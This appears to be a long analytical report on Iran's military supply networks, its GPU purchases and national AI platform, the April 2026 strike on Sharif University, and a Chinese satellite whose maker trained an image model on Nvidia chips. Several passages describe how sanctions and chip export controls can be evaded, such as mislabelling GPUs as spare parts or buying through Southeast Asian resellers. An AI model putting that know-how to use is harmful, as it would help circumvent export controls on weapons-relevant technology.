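*Inside Iran's $2.3b secret military supply network* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that a single agency, MOD 346428, imported $2.3 billion worth of goods between January 2025 and June 2026, though other reports often attribute that sum to the whole network. The agency's imports averaged about $128 million a month, more than ten times the minimum FPR reportedly sold in a year. Rocket fuel ingredients, explosives, titanium, precision machine tools and 435 Iveco trucks make up much of the known purchases. Experts consulted by Reuters noted that much of this material also has civilian uses.

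Reuters found no sign that any Western government had sanctioned the numbered agencies. The ministry itself has been on US sanctions lists since 2007, and OFAC's rules automatically block any company at least half owned by a listed body. If the ministry owns these agencies, dealing with them was already illegal for Americans. But a bank or shipping company that checks names against the published list would have found nothing under "MOD 346428".

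### Whether the goods included AI chips

No AI accelerator appears in the published accounts of these cases. The Justice Department lists networking, security and encryption equipment in Ghomi's case, and the most powerful processors attributed to Ostovari's network are Atoms. In Sepehr's case, the Treasury mentions "other computer hardware", which could cover almost anything, but gives no example that suggests an AI chip. Telesun's cargo was an antenna and accessories. Reports on MOD 346428 focus on materials for missiles and drones.

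The largest known consignments are unlikely to have included AI chips. Ghomi's 250 tonnes went to Iran between 2014 and 2018, before Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. Sales to the atomic energy agency allegedly continued until 2023, so FPR could in principle have handled an A100, but no prosecutor has said that it did.

Prosecutors have described routes that could carry AI hardware to Iran, but nobody has publicly shown that the routes have carried any. Import records alone might not settle the question, because international customs codes put AI servers in the same class as other computers, and someone who labels power supplies as spare parts could do the same with a GPU. Iran's declared GPU purchases are a different kind of evidence because the claim comes from the buyer.

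### What 1,000 H100s would weigh

A simple calculation shows how little room such hardware would need. It is an inference about capacity and not evidence of any shipment. At eight chips to a server, 1,000 H100s fill 125 servers. Each weighs about 130 kilograms:

125 × 130 kg = 16,250 kg, or about 16 tonnes

That is 6.5 percent of the 250 tonnes that FPR allegedly moved. If FPR spread its shipments evenly over the five years, it moved 50 tonnes a year, and 16 tonnes would have taken about four months. Packaging, cables and switches would add to the load, but it would still fit into a few shipping containers. Running continuously as one cluster, 1,000 H100s would need about three years to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, or less than four months to train a model that takes a tenth of the computing.

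However, weight is a poor guide to difficulty because the servers are so expensive. At $282,000 each, the price in the case against Greg Lui, 125 servers would cost about $35 million, or three and a half years of sales for a company that takes in $10 million a year. An H100 server costs about $2,200 per kilogram, while FPR's goods would have fetched roughly $200 per kilogram if its sales in those years were near $10 million and consisted mainly of the 50 tonnes. A trader of that size could not have paid for the servers in advance without the backing of a rich customer. The defence ministry would have less trouble paying, since imports by MOD 346428 in May 2026 alone were worth more than twice as much as the servers.

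Money alone would not be enough, because the chips are scarce. Used network switches are widely available, and 400 small purchases on eBay attract no notice. Complete H100 servers come from a few manufacturers and their resellers, who had long waiting lists when the chip was new. Buying 125 servers one or two at a time would be slow and leave records with many sellers.

Sellers also ask more questions about a server that costs as much as a house. Such questions helped stop Zheng's order, though Hsu got past them with a false answer. Since late 2023, exporting AI chips of this class to the Emirates has required a BIS licence, so a Dubai front company, unlike a Malaysian or Thai one, had to deceive the US government as well as the seller before the sale. An Iranian buyer could have tried to avoid the licence requirement by buying from a reseller in Southeast Asia, where no such requirement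 was in force until November 2026.

Once in Iran, the servers would together draw up to 1.25 megawatts, as much as a small factory, and more with cooling. A state institution could manage that, provided the supply is steady, since a power interruption stops a training run, which then has to restart from the last saved copy.

Repairs would be harder. Meta reported roughly 200 interruptions from faults in GPUs or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, a cluster of 1,000 would have about 80 such faults a year. Not every fault ruins a chip, but an Iranian operator would have to keep spares, as Hsu's customers did, and would depend on the original smugglers to supply them. Ghomi's customers had less of this problem because a broken switch is easy to replace with another model.

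### Trade routes since the war

The Emirates were the largest source of Iran's imports in recent years, according to *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Emirati trade statistics show that 95 percent of the country's direct non-oil exports to Iran in 2024 were re-exports, or goods first imported from elsewhere. CSIS notes that Emirati authorities respect UN sanctions but usually decline to enforce sanctions imposed only by the United States or the European Union. A Dubai trader who sent an American network switch to Tehran therefore broke American law but had little to fear from the local police.

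Between February and May 2026, Iran fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the Emirates, more than at Israel or any other country. The Emirates closed their embassy in Tehran on 1 March, reportedly cancelled the visas of Iranian residents, and carried out their own strikes, including one on an Iranian refinery. They have announced no change in trade policy, but CSIS thinks the old re-export business is unlikely to last.

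CSIS expects three replacements. Pakistan reportedly authorised re-exports to Iran through its territory from 25 April, which gives Iran a land route that a navy cannot block. Goods can also cross the Caspian Sea from Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan or Azerbaijan, whose authorities have limited ability to identify the real customer. And Iran can buy more directly from China. It suggests watching trade statistics for sudden increases in exports to Pakistan or the Caspian countries of goods with no obvious local demand.

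The import records of MOD 346428 suggest a slower change. NDTV reports that the agency's imports fell by 47 percent in March, to $54 million, and recovered to $77 million by May. The records list the Emirates as the country of origin for goods worth $27 million, the latest of which reached Iran days after the United States suspended its blockade in June. So some trade with the Emirates survived three months of bombardment. The records cannot show how much, because customs officers note where goods were made, so a Chinese lathe shipped through Dubai is recorded as Chinese.

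The shift towards China may help Iran less with AI hardware than with machine tools or antennas. Chinese factories can sell Iran the antennas they make, but to buy Nvidia's best chips from Chinese traders, an Iranian buyer would have to outbid customers in China who have paid smugglers well for them. Iran might also buy Chinese-made accelerators, but these do not appear in any of the cases above either.

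### A transit hub and a favoured buyer

On 10 July 2026, six weeks after the Treasury sanctioned the two Dubai companies in Sepehr's network, BIS gave the Emirates some of its most favourable export terms. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lets the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without a licence. It also gives them easier access to military equipment, commercial satellites and other sensitive goods.

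BIS gave Iran as one of the reasons for the change, praising the Emirates' decades of cooperation against Tehran and their "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in the 2026 war. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* also points to the country's growing importance in US strategy towards Iran. The Emirates badly wanted the change. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that by early summer Iranian drones and missiles had made it dangerous to build data centres there, while disputes inside the US administration held up promised chips.

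The benefits go to named buyers, not to the whole country. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes this as an "entity-specific approval framework". BIS approved government agencies, several American AI companies and their subsidiaries, and two Emirati companies, including G42, the country's best-known AI company. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Both the company that receives the chips and every user of them must be on the list. A trader like Green Light Computer would still need a licence for a single H100, and would be very unlikely to get it.

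BIS calls the Emirates "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade. This is hard to reconcile with the networks that the Justice and Treasury Departments had described a few weeks earlier, though the two accounts partly concern different goods. BIS was referring to weapons, missile technology and nuclear goods, which Emirati law controls. Ghomi and Ostovari allegedly traded in switches and railway computers that were restricted only because they were going to Iran, under an American embargo that the Emirates do not enforce.

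The approved companies also differ greatly from the traders in these cases. There are few of them, they run large data centres at known addresses, and they risk losing their supply if chips disappear. Their buildings have been within range of Iranian missiles. A deliberate sale from one of them to Tehran seems far less likely than a leak through a small dealer who obtains older or second-hand servers.

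Even so, the new arrangement removes a safeguard. BIS used to review each order before granting a licence, but now reviews the buyer only once, when it approves the company. After that, it relies on its export control officer in the country, the companies' records and help from the Emirati authorities. Approving a company does not establish where its servers are, and the Supermicro case centred on a buyer that had allegedly misled its supplier about where the servers were.

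The United States has turned to financial pressure against the small traders. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury added Iran's technology sector to the sectors where it can impose secondary sanctions. These punish foreigners for doing business with Iran even if no American person or product is involved. An Emirati company could now lose its access to dollars over a deal like Telesun's, in which it sends Chinese equipment to an Iranian firm that is not on any blacklist.

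## Iran's GPU purchases and national AI platform

No known AI chip appears among the goods in the Emirati cases, but Iran's government says it has bought GPUs itself. In April 2025 Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology, told members of a parliamentary commission that his office had spent a significant part of the previous year's budget on GPUs. The published account of his remarks does not specify the model, quantity or supplier.

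### A top-ten goal

The purchases are part of a plan that dates to November 2021, when Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei urged Iran to become one of the top ten countries in AI. According to *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a study by the American cybersecurity company Recorded Future, officials then reviewed the strategies of 23 countries and drew up a roadmap for reaching the goal by 2032. Iran was to invest $8 billion, train 600,000 specialists and get 12 percent of its GDP from AI.

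In June 2024 the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, a policy body that answers only to the Supreme Leader, approved the outline of a National AI Document with the same top-ten goal. It also approved a National AI Organisation under the president. The review covered 18,000 supporting documents to ensure the project was not "tainted by Western influence".

The organisation opened in July 2024, and on 13 May 2025 the cabinet replaced it with a "headquarters" inside Afshin's office. Four days later parliament approved the outline of a bill to restore the organisation, according to *Control Over Innovation*, a report by Filterwatch, a group that monitors internet policy in Iran. A headquarters official was still speaking for the national AI platform in 2026, so the cabinet's arrangement seems to have stayed in place.

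### How much money there was

The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips*, published in Abu Dhabi in December 2025, contrasts early Iranian talk of investing $20 billion with the $115 million that Iran had earmarked. The smaller figure probably comes from a January 2025 decision by the National Development Fund, which is separate from the government's budget. The fund agreed to give $15.6 million to AI projects at universities and private research centres and to lend another $100 million. If that is the source, most of the $115 million was loans.

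The $20 billion figure is harder to trace. The roadmap's target was $8 billion. In April 2025, Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said Saudi Arabia was investing $20 billion and Iran less than $50 million.

Other figures are in circulation too. Some are in tomans, which are worth ten rials each.

| Amount | Purpose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 trillion tomans (given as $83 million) | Budget that the Supreme Council reportedly approved | Recorded Future |
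| 50 trillion rials (given as $100 million) | AI development in the year to March 2025 | Recorded Future |
| $15.6 million, plus $100 million in loans | National Development Fund, January 2025 | Recorded Future |
| 4 trillion tomans | Afshin's office, 2025 budget bill | Filterwatch |
| Less than $50 million | Iran's total AI investment, according to Hashemi | Filterwatch |

Some of these sums may overlap, and their dollar values depend on the exchange rate. The first two conversions use rates of about 42,000 and 50,000 tomans to the dollar. A dollar cost about 100,000 tomans on the open market that spring, so the 4 trillion tomans for Afshin's office would have been worth roughly $40 million for buying hardware abroad. That would have bought about 140 H100 servers, or 1,100 chips, at the price in the case against Greg Lui, if the office had spent it all on them.

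### Simorgh

Iran had built large computers before. In May 2021 it unveiled Simorgh, a supercomputer announced in 2019 and designed by Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran. It cost 1 trillion rials, then about $4.5 million. The trade publication HPCwire, citing Iranian reports, said the first 42 racks ran at 560 teraflops, or 560 trillion operations a second. Another 42 racks were to bring it to about 1,000 teraflops, or one petaflop.

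Supercomputer speeds normally refer to calculations with 64-bit numbers. Nvidia rates eight H100s at 536 teraflops by that measure, so a single eight-H100 server, a type released the year after Simorgh, had about the same rated speed as Simorgh's first 42 racks.

The state news agency IRNA acknowledged that some of the hardware came from abroad but did not identify it or its origin. HPCwire wrote that Iran had most likely acquired the processors on the black market or through a trading partner such as China, but it inferred this from the embargo, without a purchase record. Officials also promised a successor called Maryam that would be a hundred times as powerful, but the published accounts of the later GPU programme do not mention it.

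Amirkabir University of Technology still runs a high-performance computing centre, which now rents out GPU computing and develops language models, according to the university's own page, *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)* (2025).

### Three farms become one

In 2024, Afshin announced plans for a first data centre built around GPUs, to open by 2025. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics noted that sanctions made it unclear which GPUs Iran could use.

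On 17 February 2025, Mojtaba Alizadeh, an assistant to Afshin, promised three "GPU farms" by June. The first would open at a university in May, and one of the best equipped would be on Kish Island and serve the oil industry, according to ANA's *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI* (2025).

Afshin's April statement was published in *VP* by CISTC, his own office's centre for international cooperation. Besides mentioning the GPU purchases, he said that 12 universities and nearly 20 companies were already connected to an AI platform. In August, two months after the June war, he told reporters that his office had procured the necessary equipment and was trying to bring all the GPUs online by late September, though there might be a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances". Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* refers to a single national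 farm, not three.

Some hardware was running before then. Filterwatch reports that GPU data centres entered a pilot phase in May 2025 at Pardis Technology Park, outside Tehran. The Arabic newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026), which gives the fullest timeline, reports that the national platform's hardware, at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, began operating the same month. It is unclear how the Pardis site was related to this hardware. Tests of the complete network ended in August, and limited trial services for selected companies and universities began in October. There appears to be no public report that the Kish Island farm opened.

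### The national platform

Afshin, a professor at Sharif University, Iran's leading technical university, unveiled a prototype of the national AI platform on 15 March 2025. The final version was due in March 2026, after a year of tests and limited releases, according to *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London.

The platform works like a small cloud company. Its GPUs run language models that customers' software can use through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. This lets a bank or messaging app offer an AI assistant without owning any GPUs. In January 2026, Hossein Asadi, Sharif's representative in the project, said 50 to 60 organisations and companies were using the platform. He estimated that one to two million people used it indirectly, through apps that relied on it.

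At the unveiling, Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads a research institute for information technology, stressed that the platform used no foreign APIs and would keep working if Iran's internet were cut off. Asadi said that international internet shutdowns had pushed many organisations that relied on foreign services towards the platform, and that it was near capacity by January.

The platform can do without foreign services more easily than without foreign technology. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, its models included Meta's Llama and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with a copy can run them offline. Afshin had said at the unveiling that sanctions would come too late because Iran "has already obtained this technology". This is largely true of the models, since developers cannot take back downloaded copies. But GPUs wear out and become outdated,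 and Iran has to find replacements.

Iranian experts were less impressed by the launch than Afshin, who presented it as Iran's entry into a global AI club. The Tehran newspaper Farhikhtegan (2025) concluded from their comments that the country still had much progress to make. Asadi himself said at the ceremony that Iran compared poorly with the rest of the region on AI measures.

### What ten petaflops could mean

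The best public clue to how many GPUs Iran has is Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's report that the country's AI infrastructure has a capacity of about 10 petaflops. Iran plans to reach 300 to 400 petaflops in 2026 with help from private companies, according to the same report. The report does not specify the numerical precision, which greatly affects the GPU estimate because AI chips run much faster when each number uses fewer bits. The table estimates the number of GPUs by dividing 10 petaflops by Nvidia's listed speeds.

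| Chip | Chips needed if the figure is for 16-bit numbers | Chips needed if it is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10 | about 150 |
| A100 | 32 | about 510 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | about 30 | about 120 |

The same claim could therefore describe two H100 servers or several hundred older chips. Two servers would be odd, since ten H100s with their servers cost about $350,000, which is not a significant part of a $40 million budget. The target of 300 to 400 petaflops would take 4,500 to 6,000 H100s at 32-bit precision, costing about $160 million to $210 million, more than all the money Iran had reportedly earmarked. At 16-bit precision, it would take only 300 to 400 H100s, costing up to $14 million. The two figures may not use the same measure, or the target may have been unrealistic.

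On any of these readings, Iran could not have trained a frontier model. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would take about 300 years on ten H100s and about 20 years on 150. Either set of chips could run existing models for a modest number of users, which is mostly what the platform did.

Al-Araby Al-Jadeed also reports that the servers' network ran at 400 gigabits per second. Nvidia's H100 servers normally have network cards of that speed, unlike gaming computers. This suggests the servers were data-centre equipment, though such networks can also connect A100s, Chinese accelerators or ordinary processors.

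IranDoc, an Iranian state research institute for information science, has disclosed that it built a low-cost AI server with Nvidia RTX cards between October 2024 and August 2025 (IranDoc, 2025). RTX is Nvidia's brand for graphics cards used in gaming and design. The institute aimed to run models such as DeepSeek-70B and Llama Vision-90B, which have 70 and 90 billion weights.

Gaming cards can run a 70-billion-parameter model because running a model takes far less memory than training it. Engineers often compress each weight to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate but lets 70 billion weights fit in 35 gigabytes. Two 24-gigabyte cards can hold that. Shops around the world sell such cards individually, so they are much easier to get into Iran than an H100 server. IranDoc's server shows that Nvidia hardware reaches Iranian state institutions, but it belongs to a different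 project from the national platform and is weak evidence of what hardware Sharif had.

### Testimony about smuggled chips

Alireza Karami, an expert on industrial uses of AI, told The National, "We end up relying on smuggled chips and second-tier solutions." He said this slowed innovation and made Iranian projects less reliable.

Karami works in the field and had little reason to invent an admission that reflects badly on Iran's AI industry. But he was also arguing that Iran needs far more computing power, and he named no chip, seller or quantity. "We" could mean his own projects or Iranian developers in general, and the smuggled chips could be anything from gaming cards to H100s. His statement is good evidence that Iranian developers use grey-market GPUs, but weak evidence that they have restricted data-centre models.

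The National also reports, without naming a source, that Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for GPUs. Based on the roughly $23,000 per chip in Alan Hsu's orders from Lenovo, an H100 would cost them about $69,000. Hsu's Chinese customers seem to have paid much closer to the normal price, so a trader with a few chips to sell would earn more in Iran. At triple the price, Iran's $40 million budget would buy fewer than 400 H100s in servers.

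Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute in Washington thinks Iran "can smuggle small batches of legacy chips" (older models), but nothing on the scale of its Gulf neighbours' purchases. This is an outsider's judgement, but it fits the small budgets and the reported speed of 10 petaflops.

Afshin's own statements are stronger evidence that the state obtained GPUs of some kind. He had an interest in exaggerating what they could do, but he was telling parliamentarians how he had spent public money. After the strike on Sharif in April 2026, a second official described the platform's GPUs as having been in daily use. Most GPUs used for AI are American designs, so at least some of these probably reached Iran in breach of the embargo. How they got there is unknown. A European Union report cited by Iran International lists the Emirates as the main source of Iran's hardware imports, followed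 by China, Turkey and India, but does not trace the platform's GPUs.

### Sahand and Chinese chips

Iran also says it is working on its own chips. When Afshin announced the first GPU data centre, he mentioned the Sahand National Project, which was to establish local chip production. Data Center Dynamics found little information about it. Filterwatch later described Sahand as an ongoing project to make AI chips in Iran. Neither source identifies a chip design, a factory or a finished product.

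Designing an accelerator is easier than manufacturing one, because a team with the right software can do it anywhere. Only a handful of companies can run the kind of factory needed to make a competitively fast one, and Iran has no known factory close to that level. TSMC could not take an Iranian order for an advanced processor without breaking the foreign direct product rules.

In November 2025 an Iranian company that designs and reverse-engineers electronic and telecommunications equipment presented what Farhikhtegan's *نخستین GPU ایرانی با استاندارد‌های جهانی* (2025) called the first Iranian GPU. Its chief executive, Majid Pazireh, described the product more loosely as hardware for running AI algorithms, which could mean a complete circuit board built around imported chips. The product has no published speed or independent test, so it cannot be compared with Nvidia's products. There is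 no sign that the national platform used it.

China is the obvious alternative source of AI chips. Iran's 25-year cooperation agreement with Beijing mentions AI, and Recorded Future expects Tehran to seek technical help from China and Russia. In 2019 US prosecutors accused Huawei, the Chinese technology group that makes Ascend AI accelerators, of misleading banks about its business in Iran. Chinese supply of AI accelerators to Iran is possible but undocumented, and no published description of Iran's platform mentions an Ascend chip.

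### The strike on Sharif University

Early on 6 April 2026, five weeks into the war, an airstrike hit Sharif's Information and Communication Technology Center, which housed the platform's servers. The university's president, Massoud Tajrishy, blamed the United States and Israel in an open letter and said the strike had destroyed servers and research data accumulated over decades (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). Reports mention no deaths on campus, where classes had moved online.

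Associated Press journalists visited the site that day. Mohammed Vesal, an economics professor, told them that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026).

Israel had said it would attack what it regarded as military infrastructure inside Iranian academic institutions, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The United States, the European Union and Britain had already sanctioned Sharif over alleged work with organisations involved in Iran's military and nuclear programmes. Vesal called Sharif "a purely academic institution", and Tajrishy thought the attackers wanted to keep Iran from mastering AI. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) noted that deliberate attacks on educational institutions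 can be war crimes.

The sanctions concern the university's other work and are not evidence of what ran in this data centre. Iranian officials have named universities, companies and ministries as its users. The officials would have had good reason not to mention a military user, but neither attacker appears to have published evidence of one.

### Damage and restart

Asadi, who also ran Sharif's computing centre, told Mehr News Agency (2026) that the attack had destroyed all of the centre's equipment. The centre's older computing service had 8,000 users, including researchers at other universities. Asadi hoped to replace the equipment with compensation from Iran's enemies, which suggests that he expected no other funding.

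Emad Fatemizadeh, who runs the secretariat of the AI headquarters, was slightly less definite in a second Mehr report. He said all the platform's GPUs had been in use before the attack and the hardware was now damaged and not working, but the software had survived because his team kept several backups. He described the first version as almost finished, so the platform had apparently missed its March deadline.

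In June, Tajrishy put the university's total war losses at about $53 million (Al Jazeera, 2026), which gives a rough ceiling on the value of the computing equipment. At the server price in Lui's case, $53 million would buy only about 1,500 H100 chips, and the real number must be much lower because the losses also include buildings and other equipment. The university had no reason to understate its losses if it hoped for compensation.

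Fatemizadeh planned to restart the software within days on computing power from private companies. Existing projects would return first, and the new design would be more resilient. Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped* describes the same plan in English. Satellite images obtained by Al Jazeera still showed clear damage to the building on 12 June. On 20 June, Afshin announced that the platform was back in service, according to the Iranian news agency ILNA (2026).

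Both can be true if the platform now runs somewhere else. But Afshin did not say where, on which GPUs, or with how much of its former capacity. If private companies supply the hardware, they had their own GPUs, whose origin is no better documented than that of the GPUs at Sharif.

The government has been developing AI assistants for ministries with help from about ten universities, and it completed the first phase in the summer of 2026. Officials showed 40 selected AI products at a national exhibition in Tehran from 29 November to 5 December, according to the news site Tabnak (2026). One of them, an assistant system from Iran's largest mobile operator, had about 1,000 users at the time.

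### What holds Iran back

In the spring of 2025, CISTC described Iran's AI infrastructure as "robust" in a headline. Afshin later made a more modest claim, telling private companies that Iran has enough infrastructure to get started and that a lack of computing power is not the main problem, according to the state broadcaster IRIB (2026). In his view, expensive data centres would stand partly idle unless Iranian businesses found uses for AI.

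His office's experience partly supports this argument. It paid the full cost of the ministries' assistants in the first phase. In the second it will cover up to 70 percent, and ministries that want to continue must pay the rest, because Afshin wants proof that they will use the product. A later IRIB report quotes him on other obstacles, such as uncertainty over who is legally responsible when an official relies on AI.

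But in January, before the strike destroyed the platform's equipment, Asadi had said the platform was nearly full and needed new equipment to take on more users. Afshin may be right that ministries are slow to adopt AI, but he also had a political reason to play down a shortage he could not quickly fix.

Recorded Future blames economic isolation, which limits access to technology and skilled people, and state control, which stifles private companies. The quarrel over the National AI Organisation is an example of the latter, because companies could not know which body would set the rules or distribute funding. A 2023 study in an Iranian policy journal had similarly found that institutions did not agree on who should do what.

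Tehran Times reports that Iranian researchers' output of AI conference papers fell from 631 in 2010 to 245 in 2014. A lack of advanced chips cannot fully explain this fall, which came years before the A100 existed, when much AI research ran on ordinary computers. The newspaper attributes the fall mainly to sanctions, smaller research budgets and changes in science policy. Output recovered to 488 papers by 2017, then fluctuated and was down to 355 in 2023.

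Soliman identifies electricity as a constraint. Iran has plenty of oil and gas, but its grid is old, power cuts are frequent, and it has too little cooling equipment for large data centres. These problems would matter greatly for the investments that the 2021 directive inspired, but much less for the platform as it stood. Even 150 H100s need only about 200 kilowatts plus cooling, which a university can supply with generators. At that size, getting the chips and replacing failed ones is harder than powering them.

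## A satellite bought from China and an image model trained on Nvidia chips

In September 2024 the IRGC's aerospace force agreed to pay 250 million yuan, about $36.6 million, for control of the Chinese imaging satellite TEE-01B. The entire budget of Afshin's office the following year was about the same. The satellite gave Iran's military much sharper pictures of American bases than its own satellites could take. In December 2026 CNBC reported that the Chinese company that built TEE-01B had also trained an image-analysis model on Nvidia A800 chips. Nobody has shown that Nvidia chips helped aim Iranian missiles, though some headlines suggested they had.

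### The contract

The Financial Times revealed the purchase on 15 April 2026, citing leaked Iranian military documents. The Irish Times reprinted the article as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026). A brigadier general signed the contract, which listed prices for the satellite and its launcher, technical support, data infrastructure and the services of a "foreign counterparty".

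The seller was The Earth Eye Co., which the sanctions research company Kharon calls a Beijing export broker specialising in countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. China in Space's *Iran Allegedly Using Chinese Satellite Images, Surprising U.S. Space Force* identifies the manufacturer as Chang Guang Satellite Technology, which runs Jilin-1, a fleet of more than 100 imaging satellites. The Financial Times credited Earth Eye with building the satellite.

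A commercial rocket carried TEE-01B into orbit on 6 June 2024 from Jiuquan, a military launch site in north-west China. China's industry ministry announced that the satellite would serve land surveys, disaster monitoring and mapping. The IRGC signed its contract three months later, under a model that Earth Eye advertises as "in-orbit delivery". The seller launches the satellite, checks that it works and then hands over control, so nothing has to pass through the buyer's customs. Earth Eye's website mentions one such transfer, to an unnamed Belt and Road country. That could be Iran, but The Maritime Executive's *Iran Using Chinese Satellite to Target US and GCC Countries* (2026) reports apparently similar deals with Malaysia and Oman.

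A satellite in low orbit can exchange data only with a ground station it is passing over, so controlling one is of little use without access to ground stations. The contract gave the IRGC access to stations run by Emposat, a Beijing company with sites in Asia, Latin America and elsewhere. Emposat also supplied the software. An Iranian officer could choose a target, and the stations would send the command to the satellite and receive the image. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, told the Financial Times that missiles had hit Iran's own ground stations in 2025 and 2026, whereas "you can't just hit a Chinese ground station located in another country".

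### What the satellite could see

TEE-01B weighs 112 kilograms and photographs a strip 14.8 kilometres wide. Each pixel covers 52 centimetres of ground in its black-and-white images and about two metres in its colour images. The table applies the reported resolutions to a large aircraft with a 40-metre wingspan, about the size of an American KC-135 refuelling plane.

| Satellite | Ground covered by one pixel | Pixels across a 40-metre wingspan |
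|---|---|---|
| Noor-2 (IRGC) | 12–15 m | about 3 |
| Noor-3 (IRGC) | about 5 m | 8 |
| Khayyam (built with Russia) | probably 1 m | 40 |
| TEE-01B | 0.52 m | 77 |

At three pixels, an aircraft is a smudge. At eight, an analyst might be able to tell that something large is on the runway. At 77, the analyst can see the wings and engines and probably identify the type of aircraft.

According to the leaked logs, the satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March 2026. President Trump confirmed on 14 March that Iran had hit American planes at the base, and five refuelling aircraft were damaged. The satellite also photographed Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, areas near the US Fifth Fleet's base in Bahrain, and Erbil airport in Iraq around the times of attacks that the IRGC claimed. It photographed civilian sites too, including a container port and a desalination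 plant in the Emirates. The Maritime Executive says Iran attacked these sites with the satellite's help, but the Financial Times reports only that the satellite monitored them.

The newspaper compared the logs with satellite imagery and with TEE-01B's orbit, so its account does not depend on the leaked papers alone. The timing cannot show how the IRGC used any particular image. Iran already knew where the bases were, but a new image would show where the aircraft were parked that day and, after a strike, what the missiles had hit. Nicole Grajewski, an expert on Iran at Sciences Po in Paris, named the same two uses.

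### Denials and sanctions

China's foreign ministry called the report untrue and told Reuters that "some forces have fabricated rumors and sought to link them to China", according to Iran International. The Chinese embassy in Washington spoke of "speculative and insinuative disinformation". Neither statement addressed the contract or the logs. Emposat said on 19 April that it knew of no Iranian or military customers, according to China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*.

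A former Western intelligence official told the Financial Times that no Chinese company could launch a satellite without official permission. That is probably right, but it does not show that anyone in Beijing approved the deal with the IRGC three months later.

On 8 May 2026 the United States sanctioned four organisations under an executive order on Iran's conventional arms. The US State Department's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) makes a different accusation against each:

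- Earth Eye provided satellite images to Iran during the war.
- Chang Guang photographed American and allied military sites in response to Iranian requests, and had earlier given the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, images for targeting US forces.
- MizarVision, a Chinese geospatial company, published open-source images of American military activity.
- MINDEX is the arms export office of Iran's defence ministry.

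Mint's *Nvidia chips trained AI for Iranian-owned Chinese satellite that targeted US bases* counts all four as suppliers of imagery, but the State Department did not accuse MINDEX of that. The sanctions support the general claim that both companies helped Iran with images, though the government has not published its evidence. The department's fact sheet does not mention TEE-01B or AI chips, so the sanctions neither confirm nor contradict the sale of the satellite.

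Washington left out Emposat and Galactic Energy, the company that launched TEE-01B. China in Space expected the measures to have little effect because a 2021 Chinese rule allows companies to disregard some foreign sanctions. Chang Guang's finances suggest that the effect of sanctions is more mixed. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in December 2023 over images that Russian forces used in Ukraine. A year later it withdrew a planned share listing, and local media reported that it blamed both the sanctions and its losses. It revived the listing in January 2026 and raised about $70 million from state-linked investors, and Kharon found that the plan was still going ahead after the May sanctions. In June the company published pictures of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters, Zhang reported in *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*.

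In September, American officials again accused Chinese suppliers, saying Iran had obtained high-resolution images from Chinese sources before missiles hit a base in Jordan and killed three US soldiers, according to Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026). Beijing denied involvement. "Chinese sources" could mean TEE-01B, a Jilin-1 satellite or another supplier's images.

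### How Chang Guang trained its model

Jilin-1 produces more pictures than people can examine, so Chang Guang developed five AI models, called CGEarthEye, to help. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the company, describe in *CGEarthEye* how they developed the models. The models range from 22 million to 1.1 billion weights and total about 2.1 billion. Even the largest is far smaller than a language model with 70 billion weights.

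The training set holds 15 million images from 10 million places worldwide. The team used one image from each quarter of 2023 for each place in China, and a single image from that year for each place elsewhere.

Nobody had to label these images. Software first makes up to 15 altered views of each one by cropping, recolouring or flipping it, hiding parts of it, or substituting a picture of the same place in another season. Two copies of the network then process the views. One copy, the "teacher", gets two large crops. The other, the "student", gets the small, masked and seasonal views, and training adjusts its weights until its numerical description of the scene agrees with the teacher's. After each step the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

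new teacher = 0.992 × old teacher + 0.008 × student

To succeed, the student has to learn which features of a place stay the same when the light, season or framing changes. The finished network can represent an image's features but cannot yet identify what they show. Engineers add that ability by attaching a small component and training it on labelled examples of what they want to find.

Yi and colleagues tested the models on public collections of aerial and satellite images. One, DIOR, has 20 categories of object, including aeroplanes and ships. CGEarthEye scored 0.826 out of 1 on it, against 0.787 for SkySense, another Chinese model. In a trial in Shenzhen, the team trained a version on about 25,000 labelled images of construction cranes and used it to search a district that contained 253 cranes. It flagged 221 objects as cranes, about 209 of them correctly.

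All the practical trials were civilian, though the introduction lists "national security surveillance" among the established uses of Jilin-1. An engineer could follow the same steps to build a bomber detector by replacing the labelled cranes with labelled bombers.

### Sixteen chips for 150 days

Yi and colleagues used 16 A800s for 150 days. Their hardware would fit into two ordinary eight-GPU servers. The total comes to:

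16 chips × 150 days × 24 hours = 57,600 chip-hours

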